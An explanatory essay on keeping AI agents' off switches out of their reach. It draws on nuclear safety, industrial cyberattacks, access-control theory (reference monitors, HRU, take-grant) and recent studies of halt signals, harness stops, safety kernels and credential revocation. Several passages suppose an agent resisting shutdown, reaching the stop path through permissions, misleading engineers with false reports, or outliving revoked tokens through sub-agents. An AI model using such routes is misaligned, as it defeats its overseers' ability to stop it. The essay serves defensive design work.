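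The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) concludes that the rule worked. The agency had put the chance of a failed scram at around 200 per million demands, with large uncertainty. Later estimates ranged from 1.8 to 57 per million, and no reactor had suffered a total scram failure since 1984. Automatic scrams had also fallen from about four a year per reactor in 1983 to one every two years since 1997, so there were fewer chances for one to fail.

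Operating experience alone can't confirm such low figures. It would take about 300,000 demands without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. A hundred reactors that each scram once every two years would need 6,000 years to reach that many. Analysts therefore calculate reliability from the failure rates of individual parts, and the result depends heavily on how often they expect parts to fail together.

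### The arithmetic of common-cause failure

Suppose each of two safeguards fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 × 100, or 10,000, demands. Now suppose a share c of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables both. With p as the chance that one safeguard fails, a standard approximation is

P(both fail) ≈ cp + [(1 − c)p]²

The first term is the probability that a shared cause disables both safeguards, and the second is the probability that two separate faults coincide. If p is 0.01 and c is 0.1, the terms are 0.001 and 0.000081. Both safeguards then fail together about once in 925 demands, and the shared cause accounts for more than 90% of the risk.

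| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards fail together | Three safeguards fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The last column assumes that the shared cause disables all three safeguards. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, a third safeguard hardly helps, because the risk that all three fail together can't fall below cp, which is 1 in 1,000. Halving that share would reduce the risk that two safeguards both fail to about 1 in 1,700, a much larger reduction than a third safeguard would give.

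The NRC assumed a stronger link between failures than this when it modelled the Salem breakers. It put the chance of the first breaker failing at 0.0015, and the chance of the second failing if the first failed at 0.19. The chance of both failing was therefore about 1 in 3,500, compared with about 1 in 440,000 if the breakers were independent. The NRC also assumed a 1 in 10 chance that the operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand. Starting from the two breaker failures that had actually happened, it estimated that the events together carried a 0.46% chance of core damage.

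### What changes when someone is looking for the shared cause

These figures are averages over the conditions a plant happens to meet. If π(s) is the chance of meeting condition s, and p₁(s) and p₂(s) are the chances that each safeguard fails under it, then

P(both fail) = Σ π(s) × p₁(s) × p₂(s)

where the sum runs over all conditions and any remaining faults are independent. Imagine a condition that disables both safeguards for certain but arises only once in 1,000 demands. By accident, it adds just 0.001 to the joint risk. An attacker who can create the condition doesn't have to wait for it to arise, so its rarity offers no protection.

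What matters then is the chance, a, that the attacker obtains whatever creates the condition. It could be a password that works on both safeguards, a maintenance computer that can reprogram them, or the help of an employee with access to both. During an attack,

P(both fail) ≈ a

however reliable each safeguard is against ordinary faults. If a is 0.2, the joint risk is 1 in 5, which is 2,000 times the 1 in 10,000 that the independent calculation gave. A third safeguard behind the same password changes nothing. Persistence adds to the danger as well. An attacker with a 5% chance on each separate attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20, unless defenders notice and respond.

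Using different credentials for each safeguard makes an attacker's job harder, but you still can't find the chance of a breach of both by multiplying the chances for each. Someone who has broken into one system has shown skill and may have found information that helps with the next. Engineers also can't estimate these chances from failure records, as they do for relay wear, because attackers choose new targets and change their methods. Engineers would do better to list everything that could give an attacker access to both safeguards and then remove it.

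An AI agent that tried to avoid shutdown would be this kind of opponent. Unlike most intruders, it might start with legitimate credentials.

### Two attacks and a stray worm

In 2017, intruders put malicious software, later named TRITON, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Safety controllers bring a plant to a safe state when sensors detect danger, as a protection system does for a reactor. The intruders already had access to the plant's ordinary control system. If they had disabled the protection and then made the process dangerous, the plant could have lost both systems at once.

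The software instead caused the plant to shut down, in June and again in August. Each controller had three processors that ran the same program and compared their results, which protects against a random fault in one processor but not against a change to the program they all run. In August, however, a comparison between the processors failed, and the controllers stopped the plant. The security company FireEye concluded that the intruders had probably triggered this by mistake while preparing to cause physical damage. The June shutdown had looked like an equipment fault, so the plant had restarted with the intruders still in its network. Salem's operators had likewise restarted their reactor after an investigation missed the real problem.

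The Stuxnet malware, which became public in 2010, may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment site. Researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. One version interfered with the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure, and a later one altered their speed. Meanwhile, the operators saw normal readings. The protection system relied on information the attackers controlled, so it could not measure danger independently. The plant's control network had no direct internet connection, but people still had to bring in files and equipment, which gave the malware a way in.

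In January 2003, the Slammer worm, which was spreading across the internet, infected Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, by accident. It entered the plant's network through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall. It disabled a display of important safety readings for nearly five hours and the plant's process computer for about six. The reactor had been shut down since the previous year, and analogue instruments still worked, so the worm caused no immediate danger.

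The worm did not disable the reactor's automatic trip, but a display of safety readings can also be part of a stop path. At Salem, operators saved the plant because they could see the water level falling. Losing both the display and the automatic trip would be far more serious than losing either alone. Davis-Besse also shows that a shared route into a plant can cause trouble without a skilled attacker.

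### Keys, one-way links and separation rules

The controllers in Saudi Arabia had a physical key switch that could block changes to their program during normal operation, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, advised plants to use that position only while reprogramming the controllers, and an alarm can warn operators when someone forgets to turn the key back. A remote intruder can't easily turn the key, because someone has to be at the cabinet to do it.

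The protection depends on what the key is connected to. If turning the key physically breaks the programming circuit, software can't reconnect it. But altered software might ignore the key if the controller relies on its own software to check the key's position before accepting a change. An engineer would need to trace the wiring to know which kind of switch a plant has.

One-way data links deal with remote access more directly. A typical link has a light transmitter on the protected side, a receiver on the other, and no equipment for sending data back. The safety system can report its readings to the rest of the plant, but a command can't return along the same route. These links apply the principle of a reactor's isolation amplifier to digital data. Their weakness is that software updates must enter some other way, often on a portable drive or a technician's laptop, and the attack on Natanz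 showed that this route needs protection too.

IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in the process industries, requires designers to keep failures of the ordinary control system from compromising safety functions and to consider common causes of failure across layers of protection. If the control system serves as one of those layers but doesn't meet the standard for safety systems, designers may credit it with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. The 2016 edition, which came before the Saudi attack, added a requirement to assess security risks to the safety system, so the attack exposed poor practice more than a missing rule. The standard allows some connections between control and safety equipment if the plant justifies them.

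US regulators tightened the rules on digital connections at nuclear plants after Davis-Besse. In 2009 the NRC issued 10 CFR 73.54, which required plants to protect computers and networks used for safety, security and emergency response from cyberattack. Its 2010 guidance described a layered network with safety systems at the most protected level and data flowing only outwards from that level. The guidance also covered portable devices and maintenance equipment, because a one-way link doesn't protect against a laptop that a technician plugs in behind it.

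Each of these measures removes something that could give someone access to both systems, or makes it harder to obtain, but the remaining risk is still hard to calculate. A plant may have a one-way link and separate passwords, yet rely on one contractor to maintain both systems.

### Do AI safety techniques fail together?

AI developers also stack safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether those safeguards fail independently. Suppose a developer uses ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together in 1 in 10 billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together in 1 in 10, which is no better than using one technique.

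Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that could make them fail. The conditions include a sudden jump in capability, collusion between AI systems, and a model that learns early in training to pretend it shares its developers' goals. Three of the cheapest techniques share almost all their weaknesses. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI system, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three fit into the same standard training process and work only if judging an answer is easier than producing it.

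Other techniques fail under different conditions. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. But debate could fail if the two systems colluded. Representation engineering, which detects and alters patterns inside a model, doesn't have that weakness, though a deceptive model might fool it. Dung and Mai suggest combining the two, but both could still fail if a model behaved differently in situations it hadn't met in training. Nobody has shown that debate works in the most capable models.

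The analysis is exploratory and relies on judgement rather than measured failure rates. Two techniques that share a weakness also won't necessarily fail on the same occasion. Still, the analysis supports the conclusion that developers should sometimes prefer a less reliable safeguard if it fails for different reasons. Suppose the first safeguard fails 10% of the time. If a second fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, both fail 5% of the time. If the second instead fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, both fail 3% of the time.

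Dung and Mai exclude monitoring and other controls on a deployed system from their comparison, but they consider these controls, which work very differently from training, promising additional layers for that reason. An external off switch could be such a layer. It could still work if every training technique had failed and the model was hiding its goals, provided that the switch didn't depend on the model's honesty or share credentials with it.

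## What does it mean for a switch to be out of an agent's reach?

An off switch is out of an agent's reach if the agent can't change any part of the stop path, directly or through something else it can change. Engineers can check this by drawing the deployment as a graph. Its nodes are accounts, programs, machines and people, and an arrow from A to B means that A can change B or act as B. Suppose an agent has a password for a build server, and the server runs under an account that can edit the settings of the monitor that watches the agent. The agent has no permission over the monitor, but three arrows connect them, from the agent to the server, from the server to the account, and from the account to the monitor.

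If Reach(a) is the set of all nodes that some chain of arrows connects to agent a, and S is the set of all parts of the stop path, the switch is out of reach when

Reach(a) ∩ S = ∅

which means that the two sets have no node in common. A program can work out Reach(a) by marking every node the agent has an arrow to, then every node those nodes have arrows to, and so on until it finds nothing new. It needs to follow each arrow only once, so the calculation is quick even for a large company.

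To stop an agent, a stop path needs arrows that lead to the agent. Arrows from the agent to the stop path are the problem, and some are easy to overlook. For example, if a monitor judges an agent by a log that the agent writes, the log is part of the stop path and the agent can change it.

This method is deliberately pessimistic. Someone who can edit one harmless setting of a program doesn't necessarily control everything the program can do, but the graph assumes they do. A chain of arrows is therefore a reason to look more closely. If there is no chain, the switch is out of reach, as long as the graph is complete, something enforces the permissions it shows, and no new arrows appear later. Computer scientists studied enforcement and the spread of permissions in the 1970s, when they were concerned about people sharing a computer.

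### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer at the same time. Earlier defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's work on the threat from a malicious user who has legitimate access and can write and run programs. An AI agent with its own credentials is in much the same position.

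The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what that program may do. Anderson pictures the list as a matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might act on. STOP is one of the rights in his example. The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, must always run, and must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

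Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while the operating system worked on the program's behalf, so the check didn't always run. The operating system didn't qualify as a reference monitor either, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it several times.

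A reference monitor between an agent and everything it acts on could enforce the permissions in the graph. Anderson's requirements also help decide what belongs in the stop path. He counts any program exempt from the checks as part of the security apparatus and holds it to the same standard. An administrator account that can bypass the monitor therefore belongs in the stop path, and so do the tools that build the monitor's software. Anderson wanted proof that those tools had no hidden entrances, or an independent check of what they produced.

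But a reference monitor only enforces its list. If the list allows an agent to edit the shutdown script, even a perfect monitor will let it do so. Anderson also assumed that the system identifies its users correctly and that the hardware, buildings and communication lines are secure. And he doubted that break-in tests could show a system to be secure, because the result depends so much on who does the testing. If the testers fail, he wrote, the system's security is unknown. So a failed attack by a test team doesn't establish that a company's switch is out of reach.

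Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, apply similar principles to AI agents. They argue that a control inside the agent's own program, such as a system prompt or an output filter, is within reach of any input that can steer the agent. Their kernel runs as a separate process on the only route between the agent and its actions. If the kernel fails, the agent can't act, and if it is missing, the agent won't start. It also keeps signed records that outsiders can check. They tested the kernel on an autonomous system that modifies its own components, using an adversary they had built to look for an escape. Of 1,000 attempted modifications, 704 targeted the safety-critical core, and the kernel refused all of those.

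Anderson's caution about failed break-ins applies to that result. Dobrin and Chmiel have stronger evidence for one part of the design, a machine-checked proof that the kernel's decision function denies a request when something goes wrong. But they assume the computer the agent runs on is trustworthy. That assumption is weakest for agents that administer their own machines, which are also the agents that most need an independent switch.

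### No general test for leaks

A company's permission graph may be accurate when drawn but wrong within days, because an agent that can create accounts and pass on permissions adds new arrows. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether anyone can predict where permissions will end up.

Their model consists of an access matrix like Anderson's and a fixed set of commands that change it. Each command checks the matrix for certain rights and, if they are there, carries out a few simple operations, such as adding or deleting a right, or creating or destroying a user or file. One command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. A command leaks a right when it adds that right to a cell of the matrix that didn't have it. The system is safe for a right if no sequence of commands, however long, can leak it.

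Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide whether every such system is safe. The proof makes a protection system imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a user, and each user owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the user has over itself. The machine's current state becomes another right, which belongs to the user at the machine's present position.
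3. Each move of the machine becomes a command that exchanges a few rights. When the machine moves onto fresh tape, the command also creates a new user.
4. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state.

No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state. An algorithm that detected every possible leak would have to do this, so it can't exist.

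This doesn't mean that nobody can check an AI agent's permissions. Harrison and colleagues say that their result shouldn't discourage people who verify operating systems, because it only obliges them to work on restricted or individual cases. If nobody can create new users or files, for example, an algorithm can always find the answer, though in the worst case it would probably take exponential time. An algorithm also exists for systems in which each command performs a single operation, but the authors consider these unrealistic. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the analysis of how hard that case is.)

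The result does matter for what an agent should be allowed to write. An agent that can write automation rules such as "if this account has these permissions, create another account and give it those" can add commands to the system. The more freely it can do this, the less reason there is to expect an analysis of its future reach to finish, so a company that wants an answer has to restrict the rules first.

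The definition of safety suits an opponent that plans, because a system fails if any sequence of commands could leak a right, however unlikely that sequence is. The owner of a file can always give away access to it, so every system would fail if the test included the owner. Harrison and colleagues therefore first remove "reliable" users from the matrix, meaning those whom the owner trusts not to pass the right on. For an off switch, these would include the people who hold its keys, and the test can't show whether they deserve that trust.

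### Take and grant

In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, pointed out that simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways, which informal arguments tend to miss. They studied a system with so few rules that an algorithm can check it quickly. It became known as the take-grant model. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes it as a graph whose arrows carry rights, with four rules for changing it:

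- **Take:** if x has a take right over y, x can acquire any right that y has.
- **Grant:** if x has a grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has.
- **Create:** x can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up rights it has.

Under these rules, a take right, which normally brings rights to its holder, can also help the holder pass a right the other way. Suppose an administrator can edit the shutdown script and has a take right over an agent, which has no rights over the administrator. The agent creates a folder over which it has both take and grant rights. The administrator takes the grant right over the folder from the agent, then uses it to give the folder the right to edit the script. The agent then takes that right from the folder. This works only if the administrator cooperates.

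When both parties cooperate, a take or grant right between them can be used to transfer other rights in either direction, but an ordinary right, such as the right to stop a machine, can't. So whoever holds the switch should have only the right to stop the agent. If they can also borrow the agent's credentials or issue new ones, a mistake could give the agent access to the switch.

Users can create as many new nodes as they like, but the test for leaks only has to examine the starting graph, and it takes time proportional to that graph's size. The agent can gain a right only if somebody already has it and a suitable chain of take and grant rights connects that person to the agent. If there is no such chain, creating more accounts won't help.

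Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, considers cases where the owner of a right doesn't want to share it. He defines theft as a transfer in which no original owner grants the stolen right. The owner may still have helped by granting some other right that led to the theft, and Snyder notes that the owner "could be duped" into doing so. He also shows how to calculate the conspiracy, the smallest number of users who must act for a right to reach someone. An off switch that an agent can reach with the help of one careless employee is much less well protected than one that requires three. But the calculation overstates the protection if three accounts belong to one agent and its sub-agents, because it counts each account as a separate conspirator.

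Information can also spread without a transfer of rights. In Bishop's example, someone shows a user a document that the user has no authority to read. Bishop adds separate rules for tracing how information spreads. They matter here because a password is information that gives its reader authority. A graph of an agent's reach therefore needs an arrow to every account whose password might appear in a file, log or message the agent can read.

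The seL4 kernel, the central part of an operating system, is built on these ideas. It has about 8,800 lines of C code, and its developers proved that the code does what its specification requires, assuming the hardware, the compiler and a few other parts work correctly. It therefore comes close to Anderson's requirement of a mechanism small enough to verify. In *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone modelled its permissions with a version of take-grant and used a machine-checked proof to show how to confine a group of programs so that rights can't escape. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* calls the underlying property authority confinement, which means that nothing can pass on authority without explicit authority to do so.

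seL4's guarantees apply only to a correctly configured system, according to the project's white paper. If an engineer gives an agent the wrong permission, the kernel will let the agent use it. Bishop similarly distinguishes a safe model, in which a right can't leak, from a secure system, which correctly implements such a model. Most companies run their agents on much larger systems than seL4 and have proved neither safety nor security.

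Cloud permissions are also more complicated than take and grant, because they may depend on the time of day, where a request comes from or a second person's approval. A doctoral thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, concludes that an extended version of the model can find security flaws in existing systems. For an off switch, a simpler approach is to assume that the agent can use every conditional permission. If there is still no chain of permissions from the agent to the stop path, the conditions don't matter.

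### An agent that maintains the pipeline

A company might have an AI agent maintain its deployment pipeline, the series of programs that turns source code into running software. The company keeps a shutdown script in the same repository as the rest of its code, and the script runs under the same administrator account as the pipeline. The stop path begins with a monitor that reads the agent's activity log and alerts the engineer on duty. The engineer then signs in and runs the script, which shuts down the agent's machines.

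The agent has four rights, all of which it needs for its work.

| Right | What the agent can change or act as | Parts of the stop path within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Write code | Every file in the repository | The shutdown script and the monitor's rules |
| Deploy | The software on the company's machines | The monitor, the activity log and the alerts |
| Read secrets | Any account with a password in the secrets store | The administrator account |
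| Create accounts | New accounts with any permissions | Whatever the administrator can change, including who may start the script |

Any one of these rights puts the switch within the agent's reach, so the company would have to remove all of them. If the company stops the agent from reading secrets, the agent can't see the administrator's password, but it can still write code that the pipeline runs as the administrator. If the company makes the script's folder read-only, the agent can still replace the monitor by deploying a new version. The agent might also disable the switch without trying to avoid shutdown, for example by deleting the script while clearing out code that seems unused.

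The company therefore moves the stop path's monitor and shutdown program to a separate repository, with their own build process, and runs them in a separate cloud account. People sign in to that account through a different identity provider, the service that confirms who a user is. Two key holders, neither of whom works on the pipeline, must approve any change to the stop path, but either can order a stop alone. The monitor now relies on the cloud provider's activity record instead of the agent's log.

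The agent keeps its four rights in the production account, where the company's software runs, but it can't give a new account more permissions than it has. Bishop calls this rule attenuation. He reports that safety is decidable for systems that combine attenuation with limits on which types of user can create which other types.

The engineers then repeat the check. They assume that the agent can change everything in the production account, and they look for arrows that lead out of it. They find three problems:

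- The key holders can reset their passwords through company email. The agent can change the identity provider that controls the mailboxes, so a chain runs from the agent to a key holder's account.
- The shutdown program stops the agent's machines by using a permission stored in the production account. An administrator there could delete it, and the agent can act as an administrator.
- The program has a list of machines to stop. The agent moves software between machines as part of its job, so the list may soon be out of date.

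The company can fix the first problem by giving the key holders physical security keys and a way to recover their accounts without company email. It can fix the other two by moving the power to stop the agent to a parent account, which controls the whole production account and has settings that production administrators can't change. The stop order then applies to everything in the production account, including any machines the agent has added. The parent account is upstream of production, much as a reactor's trip breakers are upstream of the rod drives.

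A third check finds no chain from the agent to the stop path. The redesign has two drawbacks. People now have to maintain the monitor and the shutdown program without the agent's help, and stopping the whole production account interrupts the company's other software. A separate problem is whether the order would also revoke every credential the agent has used elsewhere.

### What the graph leaves out

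An engineer can draw only the arrows they know about. A software flaw may let one program control another that it has no permission to control, and AI models have become good at finding such flaws. With their safeguards off, two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network without human help, by routes that nobody had deliberately planted, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The missing arrow may also be something ordinary, such as an exposed credential. Models used exposed credentials, among other basic means, to reach real systems during tests in summer 2026, as Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

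Nobody can draw an unknown flaw, but a company can reduce the number of places where one would matter. Suppose 40 nodes within an agent's reach can each communicate with 12 parts of the stop path, which makes 480 connections. If each connection has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hiding a usable flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^480 ≈ 38%

With only 5 nodes and 6 parts, there are 30 connections and the chance falls to about 3%. These figures are illustrative, and a single flaw in a program that both cloud accounts run could open many connections at once. The calculation is still a reason to keep the stop path small and connect it to as little as possible.

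People are difficult to represent in the graph, because an agent that works with engineers can influence them through its messages, proposed changes and explanations of what it has done. If the graph has an arrow from the agent to everyone it might persuade, almost every switch is within reach, because someone can always change it. Leaving those arrows out means assuming that nobody can be fooled, as Harrison and colleagues do when they remove reliable users. Snyder's count of conspirators offers a compromise. A company can require two people to approve any change to the stop path, so that persuading one isn't enough. That helps less if both rely on the same report from the agent, since a false report could mislead them both. At least one of them needs information that the agent can't change.

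Permissions also tend to grow. An agent is given temporary access to fix an urgent fault, and nobody removes it afterwards. A new tool comes with broader permissions than the agent needs, or two teams each grant a right that is harmless alone but completes a chain when combined with the other. If the chance of a new chain to the stop path is 3% each month, the chance of at least one within two years is 52%. A graph that the company draws only when it first deploys the agent will not show these new chains.

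Dobrin and Chmiel limit this growth by fixing their kernel's enforcement routes when they build it. The running kernel can't accept new routes, so adding one means rebuilding and redeploying the kernel, which only the operator can do. A separate helper program handles, within set limits, the policies that have to change during use. In one setting, an empty list of rules means "allow everything" for that path, so the kernel treats clearing the list as a privileged operation. Fixed rules give little protection if the agent maintains the pipeline that rebuilds the kernel, because the agent can then change the rules in the next version. For this reason, Anderson wanted the tools that build a security mechanism to be secure too.

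Harrison and colleagues suggest that before granting a permission, a company add the proposed right to the matrix and test whether it could lead to a leak. For an agent, a program could add each proposed permission to a copy of the graph and reject the permission if that creates a chain to the stop path. The same check should run whenever someone installs a tool, creates an account or changes jobs. The checking program then becomes part of the stop path, so the agent must not be able to change the program, its copy of the graph or its list of allowed exceptions.

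## Can software and revoked credentials stop an agent that manages its own infrastructure?

Software can stop an agent that manages its own infrastructure if the software runs where the agent has no rights and can cut off everything the agent uses to act. Many software stops fail one of these conditions. Some depend on the model to obey, and others run on machines the agent administers. Revoking the agent's credentials works better, but they may keep working for hours, and the agent may have already shared its access or created its own accounts.

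The table lists six kinds of stop, from the least to the most separate.

| Stop | What does the stopping | Who holds it | What would defeat it | If it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The model's response | Anyone who can message the agent | No special right, because the model can carry on | The agent continues |
| Halt signal in what the agent reads | The model's response | Whoever controls the page or file | No special right, though editing its own instructions helps | The agent continues |
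| Stop in the harness | The program that runs the agent's loop | Whoever operates the harness | The right to change the harness | Commands may continue |
| Outside authorisation program | A program that refuses actions | The operator who sets its rules | The right to administer its machine, or a route around it | The agent can't act, if the design is fail-safe |
| Revoked credentials | The services that reject them | Whoever issues them | The right to create accounts or issue credentials | Access lasts until the credential expires |
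| Deleted machine | The cloud provider's control plane | Whoever holds the parent account | Rights over that account, or machines elsewhere | The machine keeps running |

### Stops that depend on the model

An instruction to stop leaves all the agent's permissions in place, so it works only if the model is corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. A model can also obey too readily. *The Law of Stop* describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator privileges on the orders of a stranger posing as its owner.

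A website can also carry a halt signal, which is text meant to stop any harmful agent that reads it. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested this in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* with a benchmark called KILLBENCH. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests across eight scenarios, such as collecting personal data, and put a halt signal in the second page each agent visited. The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and a version of Qwen without its safety training.

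Lee and colleagues tested four signals: a direct command to stop, a legal notice, text optimised to make a model refuse, and AutoGuard, a message that an automated search selected for its effect on several models. AutoGuard is meant to lead the model to conclude that its task is illegitimate. They also ran 250 legitimate tasks on GPT-5.2 to check whether the signals stopped harmless agents.

| Signal | Harmful runs stopped, on average | Legitimate tasks completed |
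|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% |
| AutoGuard | 47% | 22% |
| Direct command | 46% | 1% |
| Legal notice | 23% | 2% |
| Optimised text | 4% | 48% |

The averages for harmful runs leave out agents that refused the task before they saw the signal. Results also varied widely. AutoGuard stopped 98% of runs by a Grok-4.3 agent that could view images. But when an agent's starting instructions were to ignore such signals, AutoGuard stopped only 16% of runs and the direct command stopped 8%.

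These conditions favoured the signals, because every agent that reached the second page read one. In practice, an agent might never open the page, or might drop the text before it reaches the model. Lee and colleagues ran each combination once and tested only web agents. They conclude that no signal yet stops harmful agents while sparing legitimate ones. An agent that maintains its own software may also be able to edit its starting instructions, which would put it in the group that these signals rarely stop.

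### A stop in the harness

The harness can stop an agent by ending the loop, whatever the model outputs, but a command that has already begun may keep running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports a test in which a user interrupted a 30-second command. In all three trials, the harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and made its change.

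In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found related faults in six widely used open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Five of them can pause an agent until a person approves an action. In all five, a second action the agent had started in the same step could go ahead during the pause, so a person who clicked "reject" might be too late. Some actions also took effect after the framework had reported a cancellation or a timeout.

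Khan's first tests used small programs without any AI model, so the faults they found lie in the frameworks. When live models used unmodified frameworks, actions went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear.

None of these agents was trying to avoid being stopped. An agent with permission to deploy software could also replace the harness, including its stop function, during a routine update.

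### A program that must approve each action

Khan's remedy is a separate program called SoundGate, which holds each action until the action is permitted and blocks any that arrive after a cancellation. It prevented every failure Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. Its guarantee applies only if every action passes through it, which is also the main requirement for a reference monitor.

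The safety kernel that Dobrin and Chmiel published in June 2026 enforces this more strictly. Requests pass through up to four checkpoints before reaching the kernel: at the network edge, in the application, at the individual tool and in the client software that contacts the kernel. Any checkpoint can refuse a request. The software won't build if a checkpoint is missing, and a background program looks for actions that bypassed them.

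The operator's kill switch sets the agent's permitted autonomy to zero. In the earlier test of 1,000 changes, the kernel allowed the 296 harmless ones and refused the rest. With the kill switch on, it refused 300 more changes, 91 of them harmless. The switch therefore stops all changes without having to identify the dangerous ones. In a separate series of 6,240 authorisation requests, no attempt to bypass the kernel succeeded.

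Dobrin and Chmiel work for ARYA Labs, the company behind the kernel, and they state several limits:

- The results cover only the kinds of attack they tried, against one system. No outside team has attacked a live deployment.
- The machine-checked proof doesn't extend to the signatures, log and policy rules, which they only tested.
- They assumed that the adversary couldn't read the operator's signing key or change the settings of the helper program that holds the policies.
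- An operator who misuses the signing key can approve anything, because the kernel doesn't yet require a second person.
- They have not established how the kernel behaves under sustained heavy load. An overload should stop the agent and not let it through, but it would still be a spurious trip.

The assumption about the key matters most for an agent that maintains infrastructure, which may be able to read the key if it administers the kernel's machine. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an alternative that treats the agent's machine as untrusted. The rules, signing keys and service passwords are on another machine, and the agent has no credentials for it. The agent never receives the passwords, so it can't copy them, which also makes revocation easier.

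Dobrin and Chmiel claim that theirs is the only shipped system in which the agent can't choose whether to call the control. They say the check in Galileo Agent Control and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs inside the agent's own program, so it misses any action that takes another route. This is one vendor's account of competing products, but a buyer can check it by tracing every route from the agent to its tools.

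### Why a revoked credential can keep working

Revoking a credential stops an agent only once the services it uses start refusing that credential. Many agents carry tokens, which are signed records of what the holder may do and until when. A service can ask the issuer whether each token has been revoked, or it can save time by checking only the signature and expiry date itself, which won't reveal a revocation. For tokens that services check entirely offline, *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) calls revocation "extremely hard or even impossible". If a company revokes a 12-hour token after one hour, a service that checks tokens offline may accept it for another 11 hours.

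Many systems compromise by keeping a temporary copy, or cache, of each permission and updating it when the issuer sends a revocation notice. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when that notice gets only part of the way. They set up eight gateways that checked calls to a file store and a database, and two receivers that each passed revocations on to four of the gateways. They then blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways.

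Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, so it appeared to the issuer to have worked. But the four gateways behind the blocked link kept using their old permissions and let through all 112 calls that reached them, out of 225 in total. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a repeat on new machines. About half the calls got through because of how the researchers divided them, so that share doesn't show how often revocation fails in practice.

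Liu and colleagues divide revocation into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a message and receives an acknowledgement. A receiver then stores the message, every gateway starts refusing the credential, and finally no forbidden action takes effect. Evidence from the first four stages can't show that the agent has lost access. In a test with a live AI agent, gateways cut off from the message allowed 344 calls after the revocation, and 145 changes took effect. When the message reached every gateway, they refused all 31 calls the agent made.

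An agent that manages a network could accidentally cause the same fault, for example by changing a firewall rule between a receiver and its gateways. The link between the receiver and its gateways is therefore part of the stop path, even though it carries no command to the agent.

### Sub-agents and new accounts

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents, each with a token that lasts an hour. The operator notices that the assistant is producing insecure code and shuts it down, but the sub-agents can keep changing and deploying code until their tokens expire.

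Some tokens let an agent make a more limited copy and pass it to a sub-agent offline, so the issuer may not know that the sub-agent exists. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved". Each token could name its parent so that a service can check the whole chain back to the original grant, but this makes each check slower. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends having the main agent pass a shutdown order on to its sub-agents. That relies on the agent the company is trying to stop, so the paper also recommends time limits for orphaned sub-agents and a cap on their number.

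A sub-agent may also have more than one source of authority. In an example from *VERA* (2026), a scheduling agent and a billing agent both authorise the same sub-agent. If the company revokes the scheduling agent's access and everything below it, legitimate billing work stops too. But if the sub-agent keeps running, it may still use the authority the company meant to withdraw.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes that every task record which grant of permission it depends on. If a company withdraws that grant, the task can continue only if it switches explicitly to another valid one. In the paper's small simulated test, an action scheduled before the shutdown still took effect when the company only cancelled the task or only withdrew the grant at its source. The action failed when the service that would carry it out also refused actions under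 the old grant.
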